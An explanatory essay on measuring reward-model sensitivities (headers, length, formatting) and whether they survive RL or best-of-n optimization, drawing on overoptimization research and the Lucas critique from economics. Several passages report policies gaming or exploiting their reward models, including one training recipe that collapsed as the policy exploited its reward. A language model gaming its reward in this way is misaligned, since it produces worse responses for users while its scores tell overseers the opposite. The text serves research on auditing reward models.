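# Do Reward Model Sensitivities Survive Optimization?

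## Reward models, attribute explanations and optimization

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. AI developers fit it to human judgments about which of two responses is better. They use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several responses from a language model. A reward model is usually a large neural network with no readable list of criteria, so auditors explain it by its sensitivities. A sensitivity is how much the score changes with an attribute, which is a describable property of the response such as its length, formatting or expressed confidence.

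Suppose auditors find that section headers raise a reward model's score by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. They took a few thousand responses from the policy before training, made one version of each with headers and one without, and averaged the differences in score. A team then trains the policy against this reward model. Afterwards, nearly every response has headers, and the responses are also longer and differ in content. The reward model's weights haven't changed, so it would still give the audit's texts the same scores. But the 0.8 was an average over the kinds of responses that the policy now rarely produces. If headers add 1.2 standard deviations to long answers and 0.2 to short ones, a sample with 60 percent long answers gives 0.8. If training raises the share of long answers to 95 percent, the same measurement on the same reward model gives 1.15.

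The example is invented, but researchers do measure reward models this way. *SteerRM* (2026) defines a formatting gap as the score of a response in Markdown minus the score of the same content in plain text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several suspect attributes by counting characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that mark bold text. Every such figure is measured on an audit distribution, the set of prompts and responses the auditors used. Training or selection against the reward model produces a different set of prompts and responses, the optimized distribution.

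### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The training data consist of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and marks the better one. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

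P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the network's internal representation of the text stays fixed, fitting amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

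The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one open reward model over public preference datasets. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and they warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers. Reporting a sensitivity in standard deviations avoids this problem, but the unit then depends on how widely scores spread in the auditors' sample. If one standard deviation is two raw points, then 0.8 standard deviations is 1.6 points, and the reward model predicts that annotators would choose the version with headers 83 percent of the time. If the spread were narrower, the same 0.8 would mean a weaker preference.

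Fitting also gives weight to any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices. In the first of those datasets, the preferred responses averaged about 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones about 624. A reward model fitted to such data can predict the choices better by rewarding length, whether the annotators liked length or liked what longer answers tended to contain. The comparisons alone may not separate these two explanations, and the difference matters once a policy starts to produce longer responses without that content.

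### Where learned reward models remain in use

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with a program that checks the answer. Liu and colleagues note that such checks work only where an answer is objectively verifiable, and that even there they measure quality narrowly, leaving out helpfulness, tone and style. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards still go through a large amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model fitted to human preferences.

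Two training reports from autumn 2026 show the division of labor. Chang and colleagues, at Amazon, train a model in eight stages and use a learned reward model only in the last, for open-ended quality. They put it last because a learned reward is especially easy to game, and this limits how long the policy trains against it. They also left out prompts with complicated instructions, since the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met the constraints. The stage raised the model's win rate from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on a creative writing benchmark judged by another language model.

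The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers. The model compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt, using a rubric of nine attributes, and returns one of five levels, which the team maps onto a scale from 0 to 1.

Both teams penalized length. Reflection did so specifically to offset the higher scores its reward model gave longer responses. Such a correction relies on the reward model's sensitivity to length, so the penalty's slope is right only while extra length keeps raising the score at about the same rate.

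### Training and selecting against the score

A policy trained on the score alone could drift a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, they maximize, averaged over prompts,

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

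where the weight β sets how much distance costs. KL divergence measures that distance:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If a fifth of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have headers, a policy that gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions, has a divergence of log 5, or about 1.61 nats.

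The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum used for the rescaling. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels when we divide by Z(x), so the lack of a fixed zero has no effect at this stage. The scale of the scores does matter, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) divided the reward model's scores by 20 in runs that also used an answer checker, to bring the two rewards closer in scale.

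The exponential can turn a moderate sensitivity into a near-total change in behavior. For the prompt on which a fifth of responses have headers, suppose scores are measured in standard deviations, headers add exactly 0.8, and nothing else affects the score. At β = 0.4, the odds of headers rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and their share goes from 20 to 65 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and the share exceeds 99.8 percent. Even a kind of response that appeared once in ten thousand samples, and that an audit would hardly have seen, becomes common if its score is high enough and β is low enough. The formula gives a direction and an ideal end point, but training algorithms only approximate this optimum, so a real run may stop well short of it or miss it.

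Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without training anything. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the header example with n = 16, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one response has headers, so 97 percent of selected responses have them.

Best-of-n selection produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although much of the literature has treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored above the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows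 without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, as is normal for long free-form answers and modest n. It can greatly overstate the divergence for short answers or prompts with one dominant reply.

### Overoptimization

Researchers had long noticed that optimizing a reward model's score too far makes responses worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the standard way to measure the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They labeled pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller reward models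 of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. The proxy reward kept climbing during optimization, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method but not runs of different methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they suspected that this finding depended on the training settings.

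*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Adding data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises the square root of the logarithm only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the law still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning. The collapse still occurs in practice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the first version of Reflection's recipe peaked early on the company's internal comparison of models and then fell as the policy exploited its reward model.

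### Three questions about a sensitivity

An overoptimization curve tracks total proxy reward and total gold reward, but it doesn't show which attributes made them diverge. Headers might add 0.8 standard deviations to the proxy reward from the first training step to the last, while readers tire of headers halfway through. The proxy's sensitivity to headers would then be stable, but the gold reward would still fall. Connecting an audit with what happens in training requires keeping three questions separate.

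Auditors can study what a fixed reward model responds to by editing texts and scoring them again, with no training run. There is still no single answer, because several measures of sensitivity exist and they can disagree about the same attribute in the same reward model.

What a policy learns depends on the reference policy and β as well as the reward, since all three appear in the formula for the optimum. If every response the reference policy gives to a prompt already has headers, the 0.8 cancels in the rescaling and training has no effect on headers. Conversely, an attribute that does not itself affect the score can spread because it tends to accompany one that does. The Reflection team found that it could forecast a behavior's spread more accurately by combining how common the behavior was before reinforcement learning with how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives.

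A reward model that predicts preferences well on the data it was fitted to may not do so on the responses an optimized policy produces, a problem Liu and colleagues treat as distribution shift. The Lucas critique in economics is the similar argument that a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another. Human preferences can also change. Reflection collected new ratings every two weeks on responses from its latest models, and as the responses improved, raters' overall preferences depended less on "coverage" and more on "focus". A frozen reward model's scoring function stays fixed, but its average response to an attribute can still shift with the texts it scores.

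The answers can also diverge over time. Once the policy puts headers in every response, adding or removing them may still change the score by 0.8 standard deviations, but the policy has nothing more to learn from that difference.

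## Four ways to measure what a reward model rewards

The 0.8 standard deviations in the header example came from scoring each response twice, once with headers and once without. Auditors who lack such pairs can compare the responses that happen to have headers with those that don't, or fit a regression of the score on several attributes. They could report the result of any of these methods as the reward model's sensitivity to headers, but the results can differ widely for the same responses. The methods differ in what they hold fixed and in which responses they average over.

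A small invented data set shows how far apart they can be. It has ten responses to one prompt, with scores in standard deviations.

| Kind of response | Number | Score | Score after adding or removing headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headers | 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Long, without headers | 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Short, with headers | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Short, without headers | 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

As before, headers add 1.2 to the score of a long response and 0.2 to that of a short one, and six of the ten responses are long. Length adds 1.0 even without headers. Four of the six long responses have headers, compared with one of the four short ones. Auditors can fill in the last column only by editing the responses and scoring them again.

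### Difference in mean score

The simplest measure needs only scores and labels:

difference in means = (average of r(x, y) over responses with the attribute) − (average of r(x, y) over responses without it)

The five responses with headers average 1.8, which is 1.4 more than the 0.4 average of the other five. No response in the table gains that much from headers. Part of the 1.4 is a reward for length, because the measure holds nothing else fixed and four of the five responses with headers are long, compared with two of the five without. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method and point out that more data doesn't fix the problem. Even an unlimited sample would mix the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it, so the measure can show a large effect for an attribute that the reward model ignores.

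### Average treatment effect

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention would change, offers a stricter definition. Write y(1) for a response with the attribute and y(0) for the same response without it, identical in every other respect. Then

ATE = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) over all responses

ATT = the same average over the responses that have the attribute

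ATU = the same average over the responses that lack it

In the data set, the average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.8, the average effect on the treated (ATT) is 1.0, and the average effect on the untreated (ATU) is 0.6. The ATT is highest because most responses that already have headers are long, and headers raise the reward more in long responses. The difference in means exceeds the ATT by 0.4 because the responses with headers would still outscore the others by that much without their headers.

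Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially for real reward models, and they compare this to the asymmetry of many human preferences. But a reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the text, so adding headers to a response raises its score by exactly as much as removing them again lowers it. Any gap between the true ATT and ATU must therefore come from differences between the two groups of responses. Auditors who want to know how much adding headers would raise the scores of responses without them need the ATU, while the ATT measures how much removing headers would lower the scores of responses that have them.

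### Deletion price

For any response in the data, one of the two versions y(1) and y(0) is a text that nobody has written. If the attribute is a piece of markup or a separate passage, a program can come close to y(0) by deleting it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), define an attribute's price in this way:

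deletion price = average of r(x, y) − r(x, y without the attribute), over responses that have it

The deletion keeps every other character. For example, one response in their study has four bold phrases and two list items, and deleting the bold turns the phrases into plain text but leaves the list markers in place. Dividing the change in reward by the average number of items deleted gives the change per header or per list marker. *SteerRM* uses a similar measure, the formatting gap, for all Markdown at once.

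If deletion produced y(0), the deletion price would equal the ATT, which is 1.0 in the data set. But deleting a header mark leaves the title behind as a stray line, and a writer who never planned headers would have worked those words into the prose or left them out. If the reward model deducts another 0.2 for the stray lines, the deletion price is 1.2. The ATT excludes that 0.2 because it holds fixed the response's other qualities, including how well it reads, rather than the remaining characters, as deletion does.

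A drop in reward when formatting is deleted doesn't show that a reward model is biased. Wang and colleagues tested 18,537 responses with two kinds of formatting (list markers, and headers and bold text). Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations and the gold reward by 0.313, so the stronger reward models rewarded this markup more. The effects also aren't additive. Deleting list markers lowered the proxy reward by 0.028, but deleting both kinds of formatting lowered it by 0.485, more than the 0.202 sum of the separate drops.

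The method depends on reliable rules for finding the attribute. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, used eight rewrites to remove formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, template phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources. The formatting rule changed two thirds of 46,500 outputs, while the self-evaluation rule changed only 0.3 percent. In 10,907 rewrites, the summary rule never removed the line that gave the answer. The disclaimer rule was less exact, since only 87 percent of the sentences it removed were disclaimers.

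No rule can remove length and leave the rest of a text unchanged, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compares responses to the same prompt from three training runs and fits a slope of reward on the logarithm of length. The proxy reward rose by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations per unit of log length. The gold reward rose slightly with length for policies built on the base model Qwen and fell for those built on Llama. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies add detail while the Llama policies add filler. These slopes are correlations and partly overlap with formatting. A single figure for length also combines quite different ways of making a text longer.

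### Linear reliance

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work with a regression. Auditors choose a list of attributes and express each as a number, such as a token count or a 1 for "has headers". They then find the weights for which the weighted sum of attributes comes closest to the reward on the audit distribution, in mean squared error. With Φ for the column of attribute values, the weights are

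g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of Φ · r)

and each entry of g is the linear reliance on one attribute. The solution is unique only if no attribute is an exact combination of the others.

The formula has no constant term, so its result depends on where the scores are centered. With headers and length on the list, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.77 for headers in the data set. If we add 10 to every score, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, it gives 5.06. Lamparth and colleagues note this dependence and define a version without it. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the attributes removes the dependence, and the coefficient for headers is then 0.84 whatever constant we add.

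The coefficient still differs from the ATE of 0.8 because of how the regression weights the data. It compares responses with and without headers separately among long and short responses, then gives more weight to the group in which headers vary more. Long responses are 60 percent of the data but get 64 percent of the weight. The choice of attributes affects the coefficient far more than this weighting does. If headers are the only attribute included, the coefficient becomes 1.4, the same as the difference in means. A regression controls only for the attributes the auditors include, and only as far as a weighted sum can capture their effects.

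Lamparth and colleagues therefore describe linear reliance as a statistic that depends on the reward model, the attributes and the audit distribution. It is a regression coefficient, not a causal effect, and a correction that subtracts it from the reward has the same limitation. They ask auditors to state their audit distribution, which might be the reference policy's responses or a set labeled by human or machine annotators. The source can matter a good deal. For example, they cite a finding that a preference for neutrality over information matched 58.0 percent of the relevant human labels in one dataset and 40.8 percent in another. Some attributes can't vary independently. A very short response has little room for exclamation marks, bullet points or headers, so the data contain few cases that separate these counts from length.

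For headers in the ten responses, the measures compare as follows, with linear reliance in its centered form.

| Measure | Holds fixed | Averages over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Nothing | Responses with and without headers, separately | 1.4 |
| ATE | Everything except headers | All responses | 0.8 |
| ATT | Everything except headers | Responses with headers | 1.0 |
| ATU | Everything except headers | Responses without headers | 0.6 |
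| Deletion price | All remaining characters | Responses with headers | 1.2 |
| Linear reliance | Length, in a weighted sum | All responses, weighted toward groups where headers vary | 0.84 |

### Rewriting twice

Sentiment, helpfulness and complexity run through a whole text, so a deletion rule can't remove them. A language model can rewrite the text instead, but it also changes things that nobody asked it to change. Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to correct for this. It has five steps:

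1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Tell a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Tell it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original response's score plays no part.
5. Average these differences over responses that had the attribute for the ATT, over those that lacked it for the ATU, and over all responses for the ATE.

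One of the paper's examples tests whether a reward model scores a movie review differently when it begins with a vowel. A review that began with "It" and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening word but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It", kept the corrected spelling, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

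The general argument divides the qualities of a response into the attribute W, qualities Z that the rewriter leaves alone (such as topic), and qualities ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). It needs two assumptions. First, each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it. Second, the reward is a sum of two parts, A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ), so the alterable qualities don't change what the attribute is worth. For a response that started with the attribute, the average scores are then

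second rewrite: A(x, 1, Z) + average of B(x, ξ)

first rewrite: A(x, 0, Z) + average of B(x, ξ)

The first assumption makes the B terms equal, so they cancel and leave A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z). By the second assumption, this difference is also the effect in the original wording, typos included. Reber and colleagues prove that under these conditions the estimates are right on average and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. They present the conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

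Either assumption can fail. Suppose a rewriter's polish raises the reward by 0.3 points when it inserts an attribute but by only 0.1 when it removes one. The estimate will then be 0.2 too high, however many responses the auditors use. If only the second assumption fails, say because a reward model rewards headers more in clean prose than in careless prose, RATE still estimates a real effect, but it is the effect in the rewriter's prose, which may not resemble the responses under audit.

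The instruction also partly defines the attribute, because asking for a "more helpful" response will produce different rewrites from asking for one with additional relevant information. Some responses have no clear value of the attribute to reverse. When GPT-4o was instructed to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases, and say they used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined. They acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality remains subjective. Cost is a minor obstacle, at roughly $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 movie reviews.

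### Tests of RATE

In the first test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much an opening vowel affected the scores from FsfairX, an open reward model. The true effect should be about zero. As they misspelled more words, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

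The second test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small network that classifies text as positive or negative and whose output should not depend on length. It used eleven samples of about 9,000 reviews. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The difference in means closely followed this correlation between length and sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the correlation grew.

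A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, a general reward model, as helpfulness became increasingly correlated with complexity. Nobody knew the true effect, but it should not have changed. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the difference in means rose.

The choice of measure also affects the results for leading reward models. Reber and colleagues tested several from near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark, and found that the difference in means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of the apparent length bias came from using the difference in means. The company NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the model reduced that preference less than the difference in means suggested, and it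 may have begun to penalize complexity.

One of RATE's published samples shows how the naive measure could exaggerate the effect of length. A terse, badly punctuated list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o lengthened and tidied it, and the score rose to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened the text again, it still scored 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain remained without the extra length. But the longer version also explained each point, so RATE's figure is for length that comes with relevant content, and padding could have a different effect.

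These tests are good evidence that RATE separates an attribute from others correlated with it in a given data set, but much weaker evidence about training. In the tests of length and helpfulness, the samples differed in their correlations but kept the overall shares fixed, with half the movie reviews long and half positive every time. Even if length had affected positive and negative reviews differently, the ATE would have been the same in every sample. Likewise, the ATE of headers in the ten responses stays at 0.8 however we distribute the headers, as long as six responses are long. Optimization can change these shares and produce kinds of text absent from the audit. None of the experiments trained a policy or selected responses against a reward model, and Reber and colleagues leave open how a measured sensitivity carries over to the behavior of a language model trained on the reward.

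### Explaining a single comparison

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) test which attributes can change a reward model's ranking of two particular responses to a prompt, which an average effect doesn't show. They generate versions of the responses altered along each of 15 hand-chosen attributes and check whether the ranking changes. They call an altered version a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking, a narrower sense than in causal inference, and a semifactual if it doesn't. An auditor can use the two together to see which changes a particular preference would survive. Like the other measures, this one covers only attributes that someone has listed or a separate method has discovered.

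Whether removing an attribute flips a ranking depends on both the attribute's effect and the gap between the two responses' scores. For example, one long response in the data set scores 2.2 with headers and 1.0 without them, so the effect of headers is 1.2. Removing them reverses the ranking against a response that scores 1.5, but not against one that scores 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues also combine many such explanations into an overall measure of sensitivity, the preference flip rate, which is the share of comparisons reversed by changing an attribute. Unlike the ATE, it depends on how close the scores in each comparison are. Suppose every winning response is long and has headers, and 30 percent of them lead by less than 1.2 points. Removing the winners' headers then reverses 30 percent of the comparisons. In a dataset with smaller leads, the same reward model could have a flip rate of 60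 percent with the same average effect. Flips matter most directly for best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking of the responses, whereas reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the score gaps.

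## The Lucas critique and tests of invariance in economics

An average effect measured on one set of responses may not hold on another, even when the reward model is unchanged. Economists met a related problem in the 1970s. Governments were using economists' large statistical models of national economies to predict the effects of a new tax or higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such predictions carried no useful information, even where the same models forecast the economy well. In response to this argument, known as the Lucas critique, economists looked for relationships that hold under more than one government policy. They have disagreed ever since about how often the old relationships fail when policy changes.

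### Lucas's argument

The models that Lucas criticized had this form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, outside influences, parameters, random shocks)

The economy here means variables such as output, prices and employment, and the outside influences include whatever the government sets, such as tax rates. Economists chose the function F in advance and estimated its parameters from past data. To judge a government policy, they put in the tax rates it would bring and calculated what followed. The calculation is sound only if F and its parameters stay the same whatever the government does. Lucas's case that they don't has four steps:

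1. The equations in F contain people's decision rules. The equation for consumption, for example, describes how households split their income between spending and saving.
2. A sensible decision rule depends on expectations. A household spends more of a raise that it expects to keep than of a one-time bonus.
3. What people expect depends on the government policy they think they live under, because it affects their future taxes, prices and incomes.
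4. A change of government policy, once people understand it, therefore changes their decision rules, and with them the equations that economists were using to predict its effects.

More data can't solve this problem, because Lucas's argument doesn't depend on estimation error. He compared the true relationships before a change in government policy with the true relationships after it. Even if economists knew every parameter exactly under the old policy, their equations would still be wrong about the new one.

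Lucas also rejected good forecasts as a defense of the models. He accepted that they forecast the next few quarters well and expected them to improve. But forecasters didn't treat the parameters as fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, they kept re-estimating their equations, and they lowered an equation's intercept when its recent predictions had been too high. These practices make sense if the parameters drift. Suppose a coefficient takes a random step each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.05. The latest estimate is then a good guide to the next quarter, but after 25 years the accumulated drift has a standard deviation of 0.5. A model can therefore forecast well for years, with regular corrections, and still be useless for comparing long-term government policies. Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting their decision rules as the economy changed.

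Lucas rejected the hope that parameters move slowly enough for an old model to stay roughly right over the next year or so, because some parameters jump. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households immediately start spending a larger share of their after-tax income. Slow changes also cause forecasting errors. The equations linking inflation to unemployment roughly predicted the first phase of the early 1970s inflation, but not how the relationship worsened afterward.

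### Output and surprise inflation

Those equations were versions of the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. The large models implied that a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the data would show the same pattern even though permanently higher inflation would not permanently raise output.

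In the model, sellers offer the same good in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market, which is the sum of the general price level p and a local part. (Prices and output are in logarithms, so small differences are approximately percentages.) Sellers want to produce more when the local part is high, but have no reason to do so when all prices rise together. They can't observe the two parts separately, so they have to guess. They expect the general level to be p̄, and it varies around that value with variance σ². The local part averages zero and has variance τ². The best guess is then

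guess of p = (1 − θ) · own price + θ · p̄, where θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

When the general level rarely surprises anyone, θ is close to 1, and sellers put nearly all of an unexpected rise down to local demand. When the general level is erratic, θ is close to 0, and they put it down to inflation. Each seller raises output above trend by β times the gap between their own price and the guess. Substituting the guess turns this into θβ times the gap between their own price and p̄, and averaging over all markets gives

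output = trend + θβ · (p − p̄)

Only surprise inflation raises output. The parameter β measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another. It depends on things like how well goods keep in storage, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. But θ depends on σ², and therefore on how steadily the government manages demand.

If β, τ² and σ² are all 1, θ is 0.5, and surprise inflation of 3 percent raises output by 1.5 percent. If the government then manages demand more erratically and σ² rises to 9, θ falls to 0.1, and the same surprise raises output by only 0.3 percent, even though β is still 1. An economist who had correctly measured the slope as 0.5 before the change would now overpredict the effect by a factor of five.

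A change in average inflation causes a different error. Suppose everyone expects 2 percent inflation and θ is 0.5. The data then fall around a straight line with a slope of 0.5, and output is 1.5 percent above trend in years with 5 percent inflation. A government that relies on this line and aims for 5 percent inflation every year will get the extra output only until people come to expect 5 percent. The surprise then disappears, and output returns to trend. The whole line has shifted, with its slope still at 0.5.

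Economists had tried to allow for slow adjustment by adding past inflation to the equation, and Lucas showed why this doesn't help. If 60 percent of each year's inflation carries over into the next, the fitted coefficients are 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. The standard calculation adds these coefficients, which gives a lasting gain of 0.2 percent of output for each extra percentage point of inflation, when the true gain is zero.

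### A tax credit for investment

Lucas's example from taxation shows how large the errors can be. An investment tax credit pays part of the cost of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits in 1967, in work that Lucas called the state of the art at its best. Their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions, and they intended it to be temporary so that firms would buy equipment sooner.

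Lucas used a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and depreciation of 15 percent. With these figures, the cost of using a $100 machine for a year is its price now plus 14 percent, minus the value next year of the 85 percent that is left. Without a credit, this is $114 − $85 = $29. A permanent 10 percent credit cuts the price to $90, but it also cuts what the used machine is worth next year, because a buyer could get the credit on a new one. The annual cost becomes $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of only $2.90.

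If firms instead expect the credit to alternate, on one year and off the next, then in a year with the credit they pay $90 for a machine that will still be worth the full $85 a year later, so the annual cost is $17.60. In a year without it, they would pay $100 for a machine that will lose more value when the credit returns, at an annual cost of $37.50. The difference is $19.90, nearly seven times the saving from a permanent credit, and investment in Lucas's model responds in proportion. He also tried a more realistic pattern, in which the credit stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one, and the ratio was still about 4.5. He warned that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust their equipment, as they usually do.

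The same credit, at the same rate, can therefore have very different effects depending on what firms believe about its future. An estimate from a period of permanent changes can't be relied on to predict the effect of a temporary one. Economists can still work out how people will respond if the government follows a known rule, as Lucas did for this credit. They should estimate how the parameters depend on the rule. When the government acts without a pattern or an announcement, people learn about the change only gradually, and Lucas thought no model could predict their response.

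### Structural and reduced-form relations

In the Phillips curve example, β is a structural parameter and the slope θβ is a reduced-form estimate. A structural parameter stays the same under a stated class of interventions. A reduced-form estimate, as the term is used here, mixes structural parameters with the conditions under which the data arose, such as the variance of the price level. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, notes that "structural" now usually means a model with an explicit economic theory behind it, and that "reduced form" has several conflicting meanings. He credits Leonid Hurwicz with the clearest statement of the original sense of "structural", in a 1962 paper. Ragnar Frisch had already complained in 1938 that the equations in an early model of the economy lacked "autonomy", by which he meant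 much the same property.

Hurwicz's definition refers to a class of interventions, so the same relation can be structural for one change and not for another. The slope θβ survives a rise in average inflation, but not a rise in volatility. The parameter β survives both, though a new way of storing goods might change it. Calling a parameter "structural" is therefore incomplete without naming the changes it is supposed to survive. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, also take from Hurwicz the point that the weaker a model's assumptions are, the smaller the class of changes for which it is structural. An economist who assumes little about how people behave has less to get wrong, but can predict less about situations that the data don't cover.

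Not every prediction needs a complete theory. Jacob Marschak observed in 1953 that many questions about government policy depend only on certain combinations of structural parameters, which are often much easier to estimate than the parameters themselves. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. If a central bank wants to know what a price surprise will do while volatility stays the same, it only needs to know that θβ = 0.5, whether β is 1 and θ is 0.5 or β is 2 and θ is 0.25. But if σ² is about to rise ninefold, the bank needs to know which case it is in, because the slope will fall to 0.10 in the first and to about 0.07 in the second. An economist can't tell which to expect from data on output and the general price level under the old conditions.

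Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) follow the same logic in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, which studies how a central bank should choose a path of interest rates to announce. Several kinds of announcement can move expectations, and economists find it hard to separate their effects. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that the bank needs to know only which paths of output and inflation it could bring about by combining announcements, not the effect of each kind.

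Heckman offers the maxim as a middle way between two camps. One camp estimates full economic models, which can in principle predict the effects of untried policies. But their estimates have often depended heavily on the assumed form of the equations, and some have been absurd. The other camp defines its results by experiments, or by the closest available substitute, and reports average treatment effects, the kind of effect that auditors measure for reward models. Heckman objects that this approach does not specify the mechanism, so it gives little basis for predicting what a different intervention would do.

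In a well-known 1986 test, Robert LaLonde compared standard statistical estimates of a job training program's effect with the results of a randomized trial. The estimates generally failed to match, which seemed to favor experiments. Heckman replies that many of those comparisons skipped the basic check of whether the models fitted the data from before the program began. He and Joseph Hotz found that the models that passed this check came close to the experimental result.

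### Super exogeneity

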